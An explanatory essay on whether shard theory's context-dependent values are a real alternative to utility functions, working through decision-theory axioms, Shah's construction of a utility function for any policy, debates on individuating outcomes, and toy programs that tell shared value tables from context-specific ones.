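# Are context-dependent values a real alternative to utility functions, or the same thing redescribed?

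## What utility functions and context-dependent values are

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent picks the option with the highest expected number. Economists and decision theorists use it as their standard description of rational choice, and writers on AI risk borrowed it. In the classical version of their argument, a sufficiently capable AI system has one utility function and pursues it everywhere. A context-dependent value is an influence on decisions that is active in some situations and weak or absent in others. In 2022, AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values are context-dependent, and that the values of neural networks trained by reward may be too. They called the proposal shard theory.

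Whether context-dependent values are a real alternative to utility functions depends on what each side means by its terms. Daniel Filan presented them as alternatives when he introduced an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP in June 2023. He asked whether AI that surpasses people would single-mindedly maximize one consistent utility function or would have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". But utility functions are very flexible, and one of them may fit the mishmash just as well, in which case the two accounts differ only in wording.

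### Utility functions

A commuter chooses every morning between her bicycle and the bus. Her history is the whole sequence of her observations and actions so far, rather than the state of the world at one moment. Her policy specifies what she would do after every possible history. An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns numbers to. It could be "arrives dry", the more detailed "arrives dry, having turned down the bus", or, at the extreme, an entire history. Whoever describes her choice has to decide how detailed the outcomes should be, and there is no agreement on how to decide this.

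The weather makes cycling a gamble. Decision theorists call such a gamble a lottery: a list of outcomes with a probability for each, say a 70 percent chance of arriving dry and a 30 percent chance of arriving soaked. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The numbers come from a person's choices. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed the method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes. A person compares a sure thing with a gamble between something better and something worse, and the odds at which she is indifferent give the value of the sure thing. Suppose arriving soaked has the value 0 and a dry ride has the value 1. If the commuter is indifferent between the bus and a ride with a 70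 percent chance of staying dry, then the bus is worth 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are set, her choices determine all the other values.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when this method succeeds. Their theorem covers an agent's preferences over every lottery that one can build from a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. There is a utility function whose expected value orders all these lotteries exactly as the agent does if, and only if, the preferences satisfy four axioms:

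- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so that no outcome is too terrible to risk at a small enough probability.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, does not change which of the two the agent ranks higher.

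Each axiom has its critics, and the debate over transitivity is closely related to context-dependent values. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, because those features stand out in each pairing. She can easily end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason to rule out such a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports John Broome's reply that the comparison either changes how she perceives the car, in which case the description of the option should include that change, or makes no difference to the car and so should not affect the ranking.

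Once the description of outcomes is fixed, the axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known example in the early 1950s. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on any other ticket. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance at $2,500 in the second. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices. The first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

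However, a utility function fits again if getting nothing when you could have had a sure $2,400 counts as a different and worse outcome than simply getting nothing. Counting two options as different outcomes because they are offered in different situations is called fine individuation. The argument that context-dependent values are utility functions under another name relies heavily on it.

The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences and leaves open how the agent produces them. According to the encyclopedia.com entry on *Decision Theory*, people can be rational without ever calculating an expected utility, as long as they choose as if they were maximizing one. An as-if representation is a utility function that fits an agent's choices, with no claim that the agent computes it. It is a much stronger claim to say that an agent has an internal utility function, meaning a single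 scale of value that is represented inside the agent and drives its choices across situations.

Philosophers were arguing about this difference in people long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts psychological realists, who think utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, with formalists, who think it is just a convenient way to represent preferences. Formalism was common among decision theorists in the mid-twentieth century and is common among economists now. A formalist can say that the bus had the higher expected utility for the commuter, but not that this caused her to take it, because the number only summarizes her preferences.

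### Shard theory and the juice pouch

Shard theory starts with causes instead. Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), posted their essay "The shard theory of human values" on the AI Alignment Forum in September 2022. Their main example is a baby who learns to want juice.

The baby's brain has inborn circuitry that responds to the taste of sugar. When the baby grabs at a juice pouch within reach and some juice ends up in its mouth, the circuitry fires. The brain then strengthens the recently active computations that led to the sip. Pope and Turner call this step credit assignment, a term from machine learning, and they call the whole episode a reinforcement event. So far the baby has gained only a crude heuristic, roughly "if there is a juice pouch in view, reach for it". The heuristic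 does nothing when no pouch is in view.

Meanwhile the brain is building a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next. Eventually the model includes juice pouches as objects that still exist when out of sight. Reinforcement strengthens thoughts as well as movements, so the baby also learns heuristics that use the model. Rishika's *Shard Theory—is it true for humans?* (2024) lists some from the original example: moving around to find the pouch, and modelling where it might be. A shard is a learned bundle of such influences, and the juice-shard is the bundle that steers the baby toward juice. It is now tied to the baby's concept of juice. The baby wants juice, but does not in general want whatever would activate its reward circuitry. This is why shard theorists expect trained agents to pursue things that accompanied reward in the past, and doubt that they will pursue reward for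 its own sake.

A child who can imagine the future can also plan, and the theory then describes shards, metaphorically, as "bidding" for plans. When the child thinks of a plan that it expects to lead to juice, the juice-shard's activity makes the child more likely to adopt it. Other shards make other plans more likely, so a baby with one shard for juice and another for company may waver between a bottle and an interesting adult. A shard need not do any planning itself. If recalling a memory of drinking juice has tended to lead to juice, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of recalling that memory at the right moment. Reinforcement does not strengthen a trick in this way if the brain has never tried it.

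Social values are supposed to form in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose reward circuitry activates at the sight of a friend's smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Many such events produce a lasting influence in favor of friendship. The theory defines a value as a contextual influence on decision-making, and a shard as a set of such influences that arose from similar reinforcement events.

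"Context" in this definition means the inputs to the circuit that implements the value, not the agent's external surroundings. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page describes a reinforced shard as more likely to trigger again when it receives "similar cognitive inputs". Hunger, a memory or a passing thought can be such an input, so the juice-shard can become active in a room with no juice in it. Context-dependence also comes in degrees, since a circuit whose triggering inputs are nearly always present would implement a value that is nearly always active.

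In shard theory, context changes the strength of an agent's values, not just what the agent does. A commuter with a fixed utility function also acts differently in different circumstances. She cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones because the forecast changes her probabilities, while her utilities stay the same. A decision theorist can reply that juice when hungry and juice when full are two outcomes with two utilities, which is fine individuation again.

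The definition is broad, and Pope's remarks to AXRP made it broader. He said that people's values lie both in how they rank plans and in which plans occur to them at all. Someone who wonders how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of a rescue by firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. A utility function over options also ranks plans, but only once there are plans to rank.

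Filan objected that people also tend to think of what is easy or familiar, and that such habits hardly seem to be values. Pope answered that the line between habits and values is partly social and partly a matter of what people endorse on reflection. Most people want to go on being good, for example, but few would mind a pill that left them better at one programming language than at another. That is a reasonable account of how people use the word "value", but it doesn't identify a distinct kind of circuit. At the end of 2022 there was no procedure for finding the shards in a given network, and shard theorists had not committed to an account of how a planner weighs one bid against another. The charge of excessive flexibility therefore applies to shard theory as well as to utility functions, because someone free to choose the shards and their weights can fit about as many patterns of behavior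 as someone free to choose the outcomes that a utility function ranks.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Two programs could advise the commuter. The first stores the three utilities from above (dry ride 1, bus 0.7, soaked 0), reads the forecast, computes the expected utility of each option and recommends the higher. The second follows a single rule, recommending the bus if the chance of rain is above 30 percent and the bicycle otherwise.

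Both accounts can describe the same behavior in this example. Cycling has an expected utility of 1 minus the chance of rain, which drops below 0.7 exactly when that chance passes 30 percent, so the two programs give the same advice every morning. The stored utilities are therefore a perfect as-if representation of the program that has only a rule.

The accounts describe different mechanisms, because only one of the programs contains an internal utility function, and anyone who reads the code can see which. Brains and large neural networks are much harder to read, and it is less obvious what would count as finding a utility function in them. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, addresses a general form of this problem by offering an account of when two representations of an agent "amount to different ways of saying the same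 thing".

The accounts can still predict different behavior in new situations. Suppose the commuter buys a rain cape, so that cycling in the rain leaves her damp instead of soaked, and she values arriving damp at 0.5. With this new number, the program with utilities recommends the bicycle up to a 60 percent chance of rain. The program with the rule still recommends the bus at 31 percent. The two programs had given the same advice on every earlier morning, so no record of that advice could have shown the difference. Afterward, one can write down another utility function that also fits the rule-following program on the new mornings, such as one that gives capes no value.

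People who disagree about shard theory are often answering different questions from this set. Some regard it as a redescription because any behavior maximizes some utility function, so talk of shards can add only notation. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that this is true even of a creature just twitching around. Others accept that any behavior fits some utility function but locate the difference inside the agent, in what it represents and what causes it to act. A more practical view is that the better account is whichever one predicts what an agent will do in situations nobody has yet observed. Still others think the contrast is real but temporary, because an agent with context-dependent values would lose things it cares about until it became a utility maximizer. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) rejects this, arguing that if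 shard theory is right, utility maximization is an "anti-natural form" for values to take.

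## The argument that context-dependent values are only a redescription

Suppose the commuter drinks tea at home and coffee at work. A shard theorist could credit her with two context-dependent values, one for tea and one for coffee, whose strength varies with where she is:

| | At home | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Pull toward tea | 3 | 1 |
| Pull toward coffee | 1 | 2 |

She takes the drink with the stronger pull. No utility function over drinks alone fits this, since tea would need a higher utility than coffee at home and a lower one at work. But we can define an outcome as a drink in a place. If we relabel the same four numbers as utilities, so that u(tea, home) = 3, u(coffee, home) = 1, u(tea, work) = 1 and u(coffee, work) = 2, she maximizes one utility function in both places.

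Critics who call shard theory a redescription think that a utility function can always represent context-dependent values if it takes the context into account. Economists routinely let the utility of a good depend on circumstances, and a person who values an umbrella only in the rain can still have a utility function.

However, the translation adds a comparison of drinks across places. The two pulls determine only which drink she takes in each place, while u also ranks tea at home (3) above coffee at work (2), which implies that, other things being equal, she should prefer a day at home. Nothing in her choice of drinks supports this. Adding 10 to both work numbers would not change which drink she chooses in either place, but it would reverse the comparison, because coffee at work would then be worth 12. Finding the right numbers requires observing where she chooses to spend the day. But she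 may want to stay wherever she already is, whether at home or at the office. In that case, the outcome must also include the place where she makes the choice, and the function becomes u(drink, place, place of choosing).

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a harder case. A dinner guest politely declines the last apple, but would take the same apple from a full basket. Her preference between the apple and nothing depends on what else is on offer, which economists call menu dependence. A utility function can still describe her choices if "the last apple" and "one apple of many" count as different outcomes. For example, they could have utilities of 0 and 2, with 1 for taking nothing.

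However, the guest can never choose between the last apple and one apple of many, because no basket offers both. The utility function still ranks them, as the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern require. One can infer that ranking from her other choices only by assuming that taking nothing is the same outcome whether the basket is full or nearly empty. But if the menu can change what an apple is worth to her, it could also change what abstaining is worth.

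Each time the values depend on something new, the outcome can be redefined to include it. Taken to its limit, this makes the outcome the agent's entire history, and for that case there is a general proof that a utility function can represent the values.

### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, set out the construction in 2018. It covers any deterministic policy, meaning one with a single action for each history. Call the policy π, and let

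U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one that π takes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π produces a history in which every action is the one π takes, whatever the world does, so its expected utility is 1. Since U is never greater than 1, π maximizes expected U. This proof works for any policy π.

On Fridays, the commuter has an 80 percent chance of going to the office after breakfast and a 20 percent chance of working from home. Her policy is to drink tea at breakfast and then, mid-morning, coffee if she is at the office or tea if she is at home. Suppose the utility function assigns 1 to the histories (tea, office, coffee) and (tea, home, tea), and 0 to all others. Her policy then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. Drinking tea both times wherever she is has an expected utility of 0.2, because it produces one of those two histories only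 when she works from home. Drinking tea and then coffee wherever she is has an expected utility of 0.8. Changing the probabilities would change the expected utilities of these two alternatives, but her own policy's would still be 1.

Shah's own version gave 1 point for each action that matched the policy and added up the points. This can fail if the policy's next action switches the agent off. Obeying earns 1 point and ends the run, while disobeying once forfeits that point but leaves the agent running for, say, ten more steps, worth 10 points, so following the policy doesn't earn the most points. The problem disappears if a single deviation forfeits all the agent's points, as in the formula above. Shah answered that he had assumed a process with no end, where both versions work.

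AI Impacts notes that the observation was not new in 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) had just used a similar construction to show that some reward function exists that would make a trained agent behave as its user intends. If H is the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, the function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H. As long as H is not empty, an agent that maximizes this reward will stay within it. The paper called the example trivial and warned that a learned reward model might not have the capacity to represent such a function, and might not be able to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Proving that a suitable function exists therefore does not guarantee that any real system could contain it.

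Policies that randomize are harder to capture. Suppose that in a café, where neither of her values is at full strength, the commuter orders tea 70 percent of the time and coffee otherwise. One can assign a utility of 1 to histories with either drink, and her policy then has the highest possible expected utility. But so does always ordering tea, always ordering coffee, or tossing a fair coin. If she orders tea with probability q, then

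EU = q·EU(tea) + (1 − q)·EU(coffee)

This is an average of two numbers, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The best q is 1 if tea has the higher expected utility and 0 if coffee does. If they are equal, every q is equally good. No utility function over histories therefore makes 70 percent the single best proportion. A utility function that gives tea and coffee equal expected utility makes the policy optimal, but it does not specify the proportion, which a shard theorist would hope to explain by the relative strength of the two pulls.

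A defender of the translation can recover it by counting whatever does the randomizing as an observation. If someone orders tea whenever the second hand of her watch is in the first 42 seconds of the minute, her policy is deterministic once the history includes the watch, and Shah's function fits again. Economists also have models in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility. These models preserve the proportion of times she orders tea, but their agents sometimes choose the option with lower utility, so they no longer maximize the function.

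### Shards as subagents and as parts of a utility function

The same objection has been raised against shard theory directly. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examined how training affects an agent's incentives to gain power. It assumed that a trained agent has learned a goal and, for simplicity, treated that goal as a reward function. When Krakovna posted the work online, Turner objected that trained networks do not in practice learn a reward function and optimize it.

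Krakovna replied that she understood what kind of mathematical object a utility function is, but not what kind a shard is. It could be a policy, a utility function restricted to a particular context, or something else. As far as she could tell, one could still treat shards as "contextually activated subagents with utility functions".

A subagent is a part of an agent that has goals of its own. The commuter would have one for home, with the utilities 3 for tea and 1 for coffee, and one for work, with 1 for tea and 2 for coffee. Let w₁ and w₂ stand for how active each of them is in context c. Then

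U(drink, c) = w₁(c)·u₁(drink) + w₂(c)·u₂(drink)

At home w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and at work w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1. In the café both might be between 0 and 1. The right-hand side of the equation is a list of context-dependent values, and the left-hand side is a single utility function over drinks in contexts.

Krakovna's suggestion can mean two things. If it means only that each subagent behaves as if it had a utility function, it is certainly correct, because one can apply Shah's construction to each context separately, but it would be equally correct if the home "subagent" were a bare reflex. The suggestion is more interesting if it means that each shard internally evaluates outcomes and selects the best. That could be false. A home subagent that really pursued its own utilities might have a reason to keep the commuter at home, where it has control, while a simple pull toward tea would have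 no such effect. Shard theory allows for shards that do no planning, so under that theory the second claim need not hold for every shard.

Still, the challenge was fair. Turner granted that he had no alternative formalism, and said he would rather be informal and right than formal and wrong. That is a reasonable defense of his views about trained networks, but it does not answer Krakovna's question. Until shard theorists say what kind of object a shard is, they can hardly prove that it differs in kind from a utility function.

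Some proponents of shard theory have described it in terms of utility. David Udell, who wrote an early summary of the theory, called shards factored utility functions. Factoring a function means breaking it into smaller functions that each depend on only a few features of the situation. In Udell's account, a person's whole utility function would contain far too much information for a brain to represent, so the brain instead uses computations that switch on when a relevant opportunity appears. He concluded that one can understand shard theory as an elaboration of the standard model of an agent, for agents with limited computing power.

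If Udell is right, the two sides don't disagree, and shards are how a brain with limited capacity manages without storing the whole utility function. But calling shards "factored" assumes there is a whole function to divide. According to shard theory, the pieces come first, each from its own series of reinforcement events, and nothing in that process checks them against a common standard. When the commuter works from home, the kitchen and the open laptop are both present, and her two values favor different drinks. If both values approximate an underlying utility function, one drink is in fact worth more to her, and she may choose the wrong one. Without such a function, her choice settles the question, and a utility function written afterward will record it. Udell's description doesn't establish which of these is true of her.

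### A translation that fits everything and runs both ways

Shah concluded from his construction that maximizing expected utility is a vacuous constraint, so one cannot infer from it that an intelligent system will pursue goals. The LessWrong post *coherence of caches and agents* makes the same observation about utility functions over whole trajectories and calls it "not very interesting". Even a rock, which does nothing after every history, maximizes a utility function in this sense.

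This considerably weakens the redescription argument, which is supposed to show that an agent with context-dependent values is the kind of agent that classical AI-risk theory described. That theory was about agents with preferences about how the world ends up, and a rock has no such preferences. If outcomes are states of the world, described without the agent's path to them, then the claim that an agent maximizes one utility function over them is a bold one, and context-dependent values are a real alternative. If outcomes are entire histories, the claim is true of everything, and it is no longer the claim that shard theorists deny.

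Maximizing a function is also different from having preferences that the function represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "represents" for a function whose expected value orders all lotteries as the agent does. Shah's function rarely meets this standard. It assigns 0 both to a day on which the commuter has coffee with breakfast and to a day on which she burns down the kitchen. If she prefers one to the other, the function does not represent her preferences, even though her policy maximizes it.

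A critic of shard theory could reply that the utility function need not be defined over whole histories. The function u(drink, place) does exclude some behavior. For example, an agent that maximizes it will not switch from tea to coffee at home because it is Tuesday. This reply is correct, and it is the better version of the redescription argument, but it depends on a limit on how finely outcomes may be described, and the critic has to defend that limit.

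The translation also works in the opposite direction. A utility maximizer is an agent with one value that is always active, so the formula with w₁ and w₂ would have a single term with a weight of 1 in every context. One can also reverse Shah's construction by positing, for each history, a value that is active only after that history and favors the action the policy takes there. Every deterministic policy, including a utility maximizer's, is then the policy of an agent with context-dependent values.

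If being translatable made shards mere notation for utility functions, it would also make utility functions mere notation for shards. A critic might prefer utility functions because they give a shorter description, but the critic would then be conceding that there are two accounts to choose between. Translating utility functions into shards also shows how flexible shard theory becomes if any difference between two histories counts as a difference in context. Shard theory limits this flexibility somewhat by requiring that the influences in one shard come from similar reinforcement events, but it leaves open how similar the events have to be.

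### Which differences between outcomes count

Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about how finely one may describe outcomes, mostly in connection with transitivity. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells John Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle (home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home).

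Maurice does not seem irrational. Fine individuation removes the cycle by splitting H into two options, staying home without being a coward and staying home as a coward. He ranks the first highest and the second lowest, with Rome and the mountains in between.

Broome saw that this method is too permissive, because it can remove any cycle. Given A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, we can divide A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Filipović applies the method to an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat stock to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of strong feelings that depend on which two companies he is comparing. His preferences look plainly irrational, yet dividing the options in the same way makes them transitive. If every such division is legitimate,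 transitivity rules out nothing. That is a serious problem for anyone who follows David Hume in holding that no single preference is irrational and that reason only rules out inconsistent combinations, because no combination would then be inconsistent.

James Dreier went further in *Rational preference* (1996), pointing out that choices alone can never reveal a cycle in someone's preferences, because the options they face on different occasions always differ in some way, even if only in when they are offered. Shah's construction likewise relies on being free to distinguish options by any detail.

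Two people can behave identically but care about different things. Anna and Ben both drink tea at home and coffee at work, and the same four numbers describe both of them. For Anna, tea at home is a family ritual that she would be sorry to lose, and coffee is part of being with her colleagues. She cares about having each drink in its place. Ben's coffee drinking is a habit set off by the smell of the office corridor. He does want coffee when he smells it, and would pay extra for it, but he doesn't care which drink he has where.

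If any difference in context can make two outcomes distinct, both people satisfy the axioms, as would anyone else. If only the drink counts, both violate them, since each prefers tea to coffee in some contexts and coffee to tea in others. Under that second rule the axioms do exclude some preferences, but they also exclude those of a person who wants an umbrella only in the rain. The more interesting proposals allow some distinctions between outcomes but not all.

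Broome's own rule counts two outcomes as different when some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other, and as the same outcome when none would. Alternatively, one may divide outcomes as finely as one likes, but must be indifferent wherever no such difference exists. Anna presumably passes, because a family ritual is a sensible thing to value. Ben does not. If the corridor's smell is no reason to prefer coffee in one place to coffee in another, then he has to be indifferent between them, and likewise for tea. Put those indifferences together with his choices:

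tea at home ≻ coffee at home ~ coffee at work ≻ tea at work ~ tea at home

This is still a cycle, even though the outcomes include the place. So under Broome's rule, an agent with context-dependent values may satisfy the axioms or break them, depending on whether its contexts supply good reasons. If shard theory is right, we should expect a fair number of agents like Ben, because reinforcement strengthens whatever was active shortly before the reward, and some of the cues that come to trigger a value will have been present by accident.

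The drawback is that somebody has to decide which preferences are rational, which followers of Hume wanted to avoid. Filipović also doubts that anyone can decide this without circularity. Suppose Maurice feels silly at the thought of turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. To know whether that feeling makes staying home a different outcome, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying home, and to know that, we need to know whether Maurice may reasonably treat staying home with the feeling as different from staying home without it. And if feeling silly is enough, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about Volkswagen are not.

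Dreier wanted to keep the axioms meaningful without judging anyone's tastes, so he let the agent's own attitudes decide. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) describes the test as asking Maurice whether he cares that the alternative to mountaineering is staying home. If he does, he should prefer "staying home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, since that involves no cowardice. If he had never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and did not care, his preferences are irrational.

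Under Dreier's rule Anna still passes and Ben still fails, but the reason no longer depends on whether family rituals are worth caring about. Ben would pass too if he came to love the contrast between coffee in a corridor that smells of coffee and tea in a kitchen that doesn't. The rule therefore depends on whether the context is part of what the agent wants or merely triggers the want. Fine individuation loses this distinction when it includes every trigger in the description of the outcome. For example, hunger may make shard theory's juice-shard more active, but it does not follow that the baby wants juice-while-hungry, or would try to get hungry in order to have it.

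The test is hard to apply because nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying home with Rome as the alternative. In that choice, the alternative to staying home would be mountaineering. Dreier calls such preferences impractical, and no behavior can reveal them. One can ask Maurice what he thinks, but people can be wrong about their own motives, and a baby cannot answer.

Mamou also argues that the test gives the wrong result in some cases. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for different reasons. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But visiting Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed home, so she picks home over Rome. Her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's, yet she fails the test as stated because she would not prefer staying home to the mountains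 even when the alternative was Rome. Someone else with Mauricette's reasons might happen to prefer home in that imaginary comparison. She would pass, though that preference has nothing to do with what produced her cycle. One could repair the test by checking every comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks this would demand far too much of the agent.

Mamou's own answer is that decision theory takes the description of a choice as given. It assumes that the description includes everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory of how agents represent their options would have to determine whether it does. Given such a theory, the axioms would again rule out some patterns of choice. Anna satisfies them if she represents her options as drinks in places, but Ben violates them if he represents his simply as tea and coffee. This answer is attractive, but it leaves the difficult question open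 because the theory of representation does not yet exist.

Sen also concluded from cases like his dinner guest that one cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or the norms she follows. In another of his examples, a guest picks a big apple over an orange and the orange over a small apple. But she picks the small apple over the big one, because it would be rude to leave the host the smaller of two apples. Someone who knew only her choices would see a cycle, while someone who also knew about the manners would see that she likes big apples and tries not to be greedy.

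Filipović thinks that the search for the right rule is futile, because each candidate either permits too much or lacks a justification. He suggests keeping the coarse outcomes and accepting that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others. Herb's cycle can still count as a mistake because he is investing for a return, while Maurice's need not. On this view, Anna and Ben both lack a utility function over drinks, and whether that is a fault depends on whether transitivity is required when choosing drinks. Of all these positions, this one best supports the idea that context-dependent values are a real alternative. Its weakness is that it needs a principled way to separate domains, which may be as hard as separating outcomes.

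The redescription argument is therefore sound as a claim about translation. For any deterministic agent with context-dependent values, there is a utility function that its policy maximizes, and no observation of its behavior could refute this. But it does not follow that the agent works the way a utility maximizer was supposed to. Writing down Shah's function requires already knowing what the agent does after every history, so the function cannot explain where the policy came from. It also doesn't distinguish Anna from Ben, although if someone brought the smell of the corridor into their kitchens, Ben would make coffee and Anna would open a window and make tea.

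## The argument that the difference lies inside the agent

Anna and Ben make the same choices, and one utility function fits them both, but they would react differently if they smelled the office corridor at home. Defenders of shard theory often have this kind of difference in mind. They hold that the dispute is about what an agent represents and what causes its choices, so a utility function that merely fits the choices doesn't settle it.

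Turner distinguishes utility as a yardstick for making trade-offs in a particular context from utility as a target that an agent optimizes everywhere. His example is an agent that cares about ice cream and diamonds. Suppose it values a scoop of ice cream at 1 and a diamond at 50. If these numbers are a yardstick, the agent uses them when it has to choose between the two, for instance when stopping for ice cream would mean missing a chance at a diamond. On an afternoon when it has no prospect of getting either, the numbers don't affect what it does. If they are a target, the agent spends that afternoon working out how to get diamonds, because nothing else it could do scores as high.

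The trade-offs are the same in both cases, but the warnings in classical AI-risk theory were about the agent with a target. Turner expects people to build AI systems that act autonomously, but he told the researcher Wei Dai that he doesn't believe those systems will have the specific internal structure the theory assumes.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, reached a related view by asking what it means to maximize expected utility. If behavior alone defines an agent's utility function, Shah's construction shows that every agent maximizes one, so a theory of goals needs something more. AI Impacts had tried to provide it by arguing that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. But it then suggested that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines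 preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection still applies.

Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. A reader replied that a points system would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this to how economists use utilities. He worried instead about a doctor who tries to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because thinking about livers in this way would make the doctor understand them less well.

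Ngo's criticism is also a problem for shard theorists. If nobody can say what it would mean for a real agent to contain a utility function, then nobody can say exactly what shard theorists are denying. But we can say what it would mean for a small enough program to contain one.

### Two programs with the same record

Two programs choose drinks for a child. At home the choice is between juice and milk, at school between juice and water, and at the park between milk and water. Each program picks the available drink with the highest number. Program A has one table of values, which it consults everywhere, and program B has a separate table for each place:

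| | Juice | Milk | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, everywhere | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Program B, at home | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Program B, at school | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Program B, at the park | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each zero is a starting value that training never changed, because that drink was never on offer in that place. Both programs choose juice at home and at school, and milk at the park, so their training records are identical.

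The redescription argument is right that program B also maximizes a utility function, since we can read its nine numbers as u(drink, place). But program A has only three numbers. It stores one value for juice and uses it both at home and at school, whereas program B stores two values that happen to be equal. This doesn't affect what the programs do until something changes.

The most direct test is to edit a value. A programmer finds the number each program reads when it evaluates juice at home, and lowers it from 3 to 0. Both programs then switch to milk at home. At school, program A switches to water because it reads the same number there, while program B still chooses juice.

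The right number is much harder to find in a brain or a large neural network, but one can often change what something is worth to the agent. Suppose that whenever the child complains, both programs subtract 2.5 from the number they just used. The child stops liking juice and complains once, at home. The number each program uses for juice at home falls to 0.5, and both switch to milk there. On the next school day, A chooses water and B chooses juice. Only the first choice at school counts as evidence, because B would learn from a complaint there too.

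A more sophisticated agent with a single value for juice might conclude that the carton at home had gone sour, and sensibly keep choosing juice at school. It would then look like program B because of its beliefs, even though it has only one value. The experimenter has to rule this out, for example by making it clear that the child now dislikes all juice.

The programs can also choose differently in new situations. Suppose both have their original numbers again, and the school runs out of juice and offers milk instead. Program A chooses milk over water, as it does at the park. Program B chooses water, because its number for milk at school is still 0. B has no table for the child's grandmother's house, so its choice there depends on how it selects one. If it uses the table for the most similar place, it will probably use the one for home and choose juice over milk, as A would. Successful transfer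 to a new situation is therefore weak evidence for a shared table, unless separate tables would lead to a different choice there.

Finally, suppose we retrain the programs on a single case, because a teacher wants the child to have water at school. Each time a program picks juice there, the training lowers its number for juice by 0.25 and raises its number for water by 0.25. Water overtakes juice after five corrections, at 2.25 against 1.75. Nothing else changes in program B. Program A, however, now also picks milk over juice at home (2 against 1.75) and water over milk at the park (2.25 against 2), although nobody trained it to do either.

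Further training cannot restore program A's old choices at home and at the park while keeping its new one at school, because a single ranking would have to put juice above milk, milk above water, and water above juice. Program B can learn all three choices because it uses a different table for each comparison. So an agent that can learn and keep such a cycle isn't choosing drinks by a single ranking of the drinks themselves.

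The four tests show whether values are shared across situations, but not whether the agent only compares options by those values or also tries to bring about what it values. Both programs use their numbers only to compare the drinks in front of them, and neither does anything to bring juice within reach. Program A has an internal utility function, but it is not the kind of agent that classical AI-risk theorists warned about. To tell whether an agent is of that kind, one would have to see what it does when no drinks are on offer.

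### Whether choices are all there is to explain

Economists had a similar debate about whether an agent's inner workings matter when some of them began to use evidence from psychology and brain research. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer argued that choices are the only evidence economics needs. They argued that if a theory inspired by psychology predicts new choices, observing choices is enough to test it, and if it predicts no new choices, it adds nothing. The charge that shards are only new notation is the second part of this argument.

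The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), agreed with Gul and Pesendorfer that if two fields study entirely different things, results in one cannot contradict the other. But he complained that they come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

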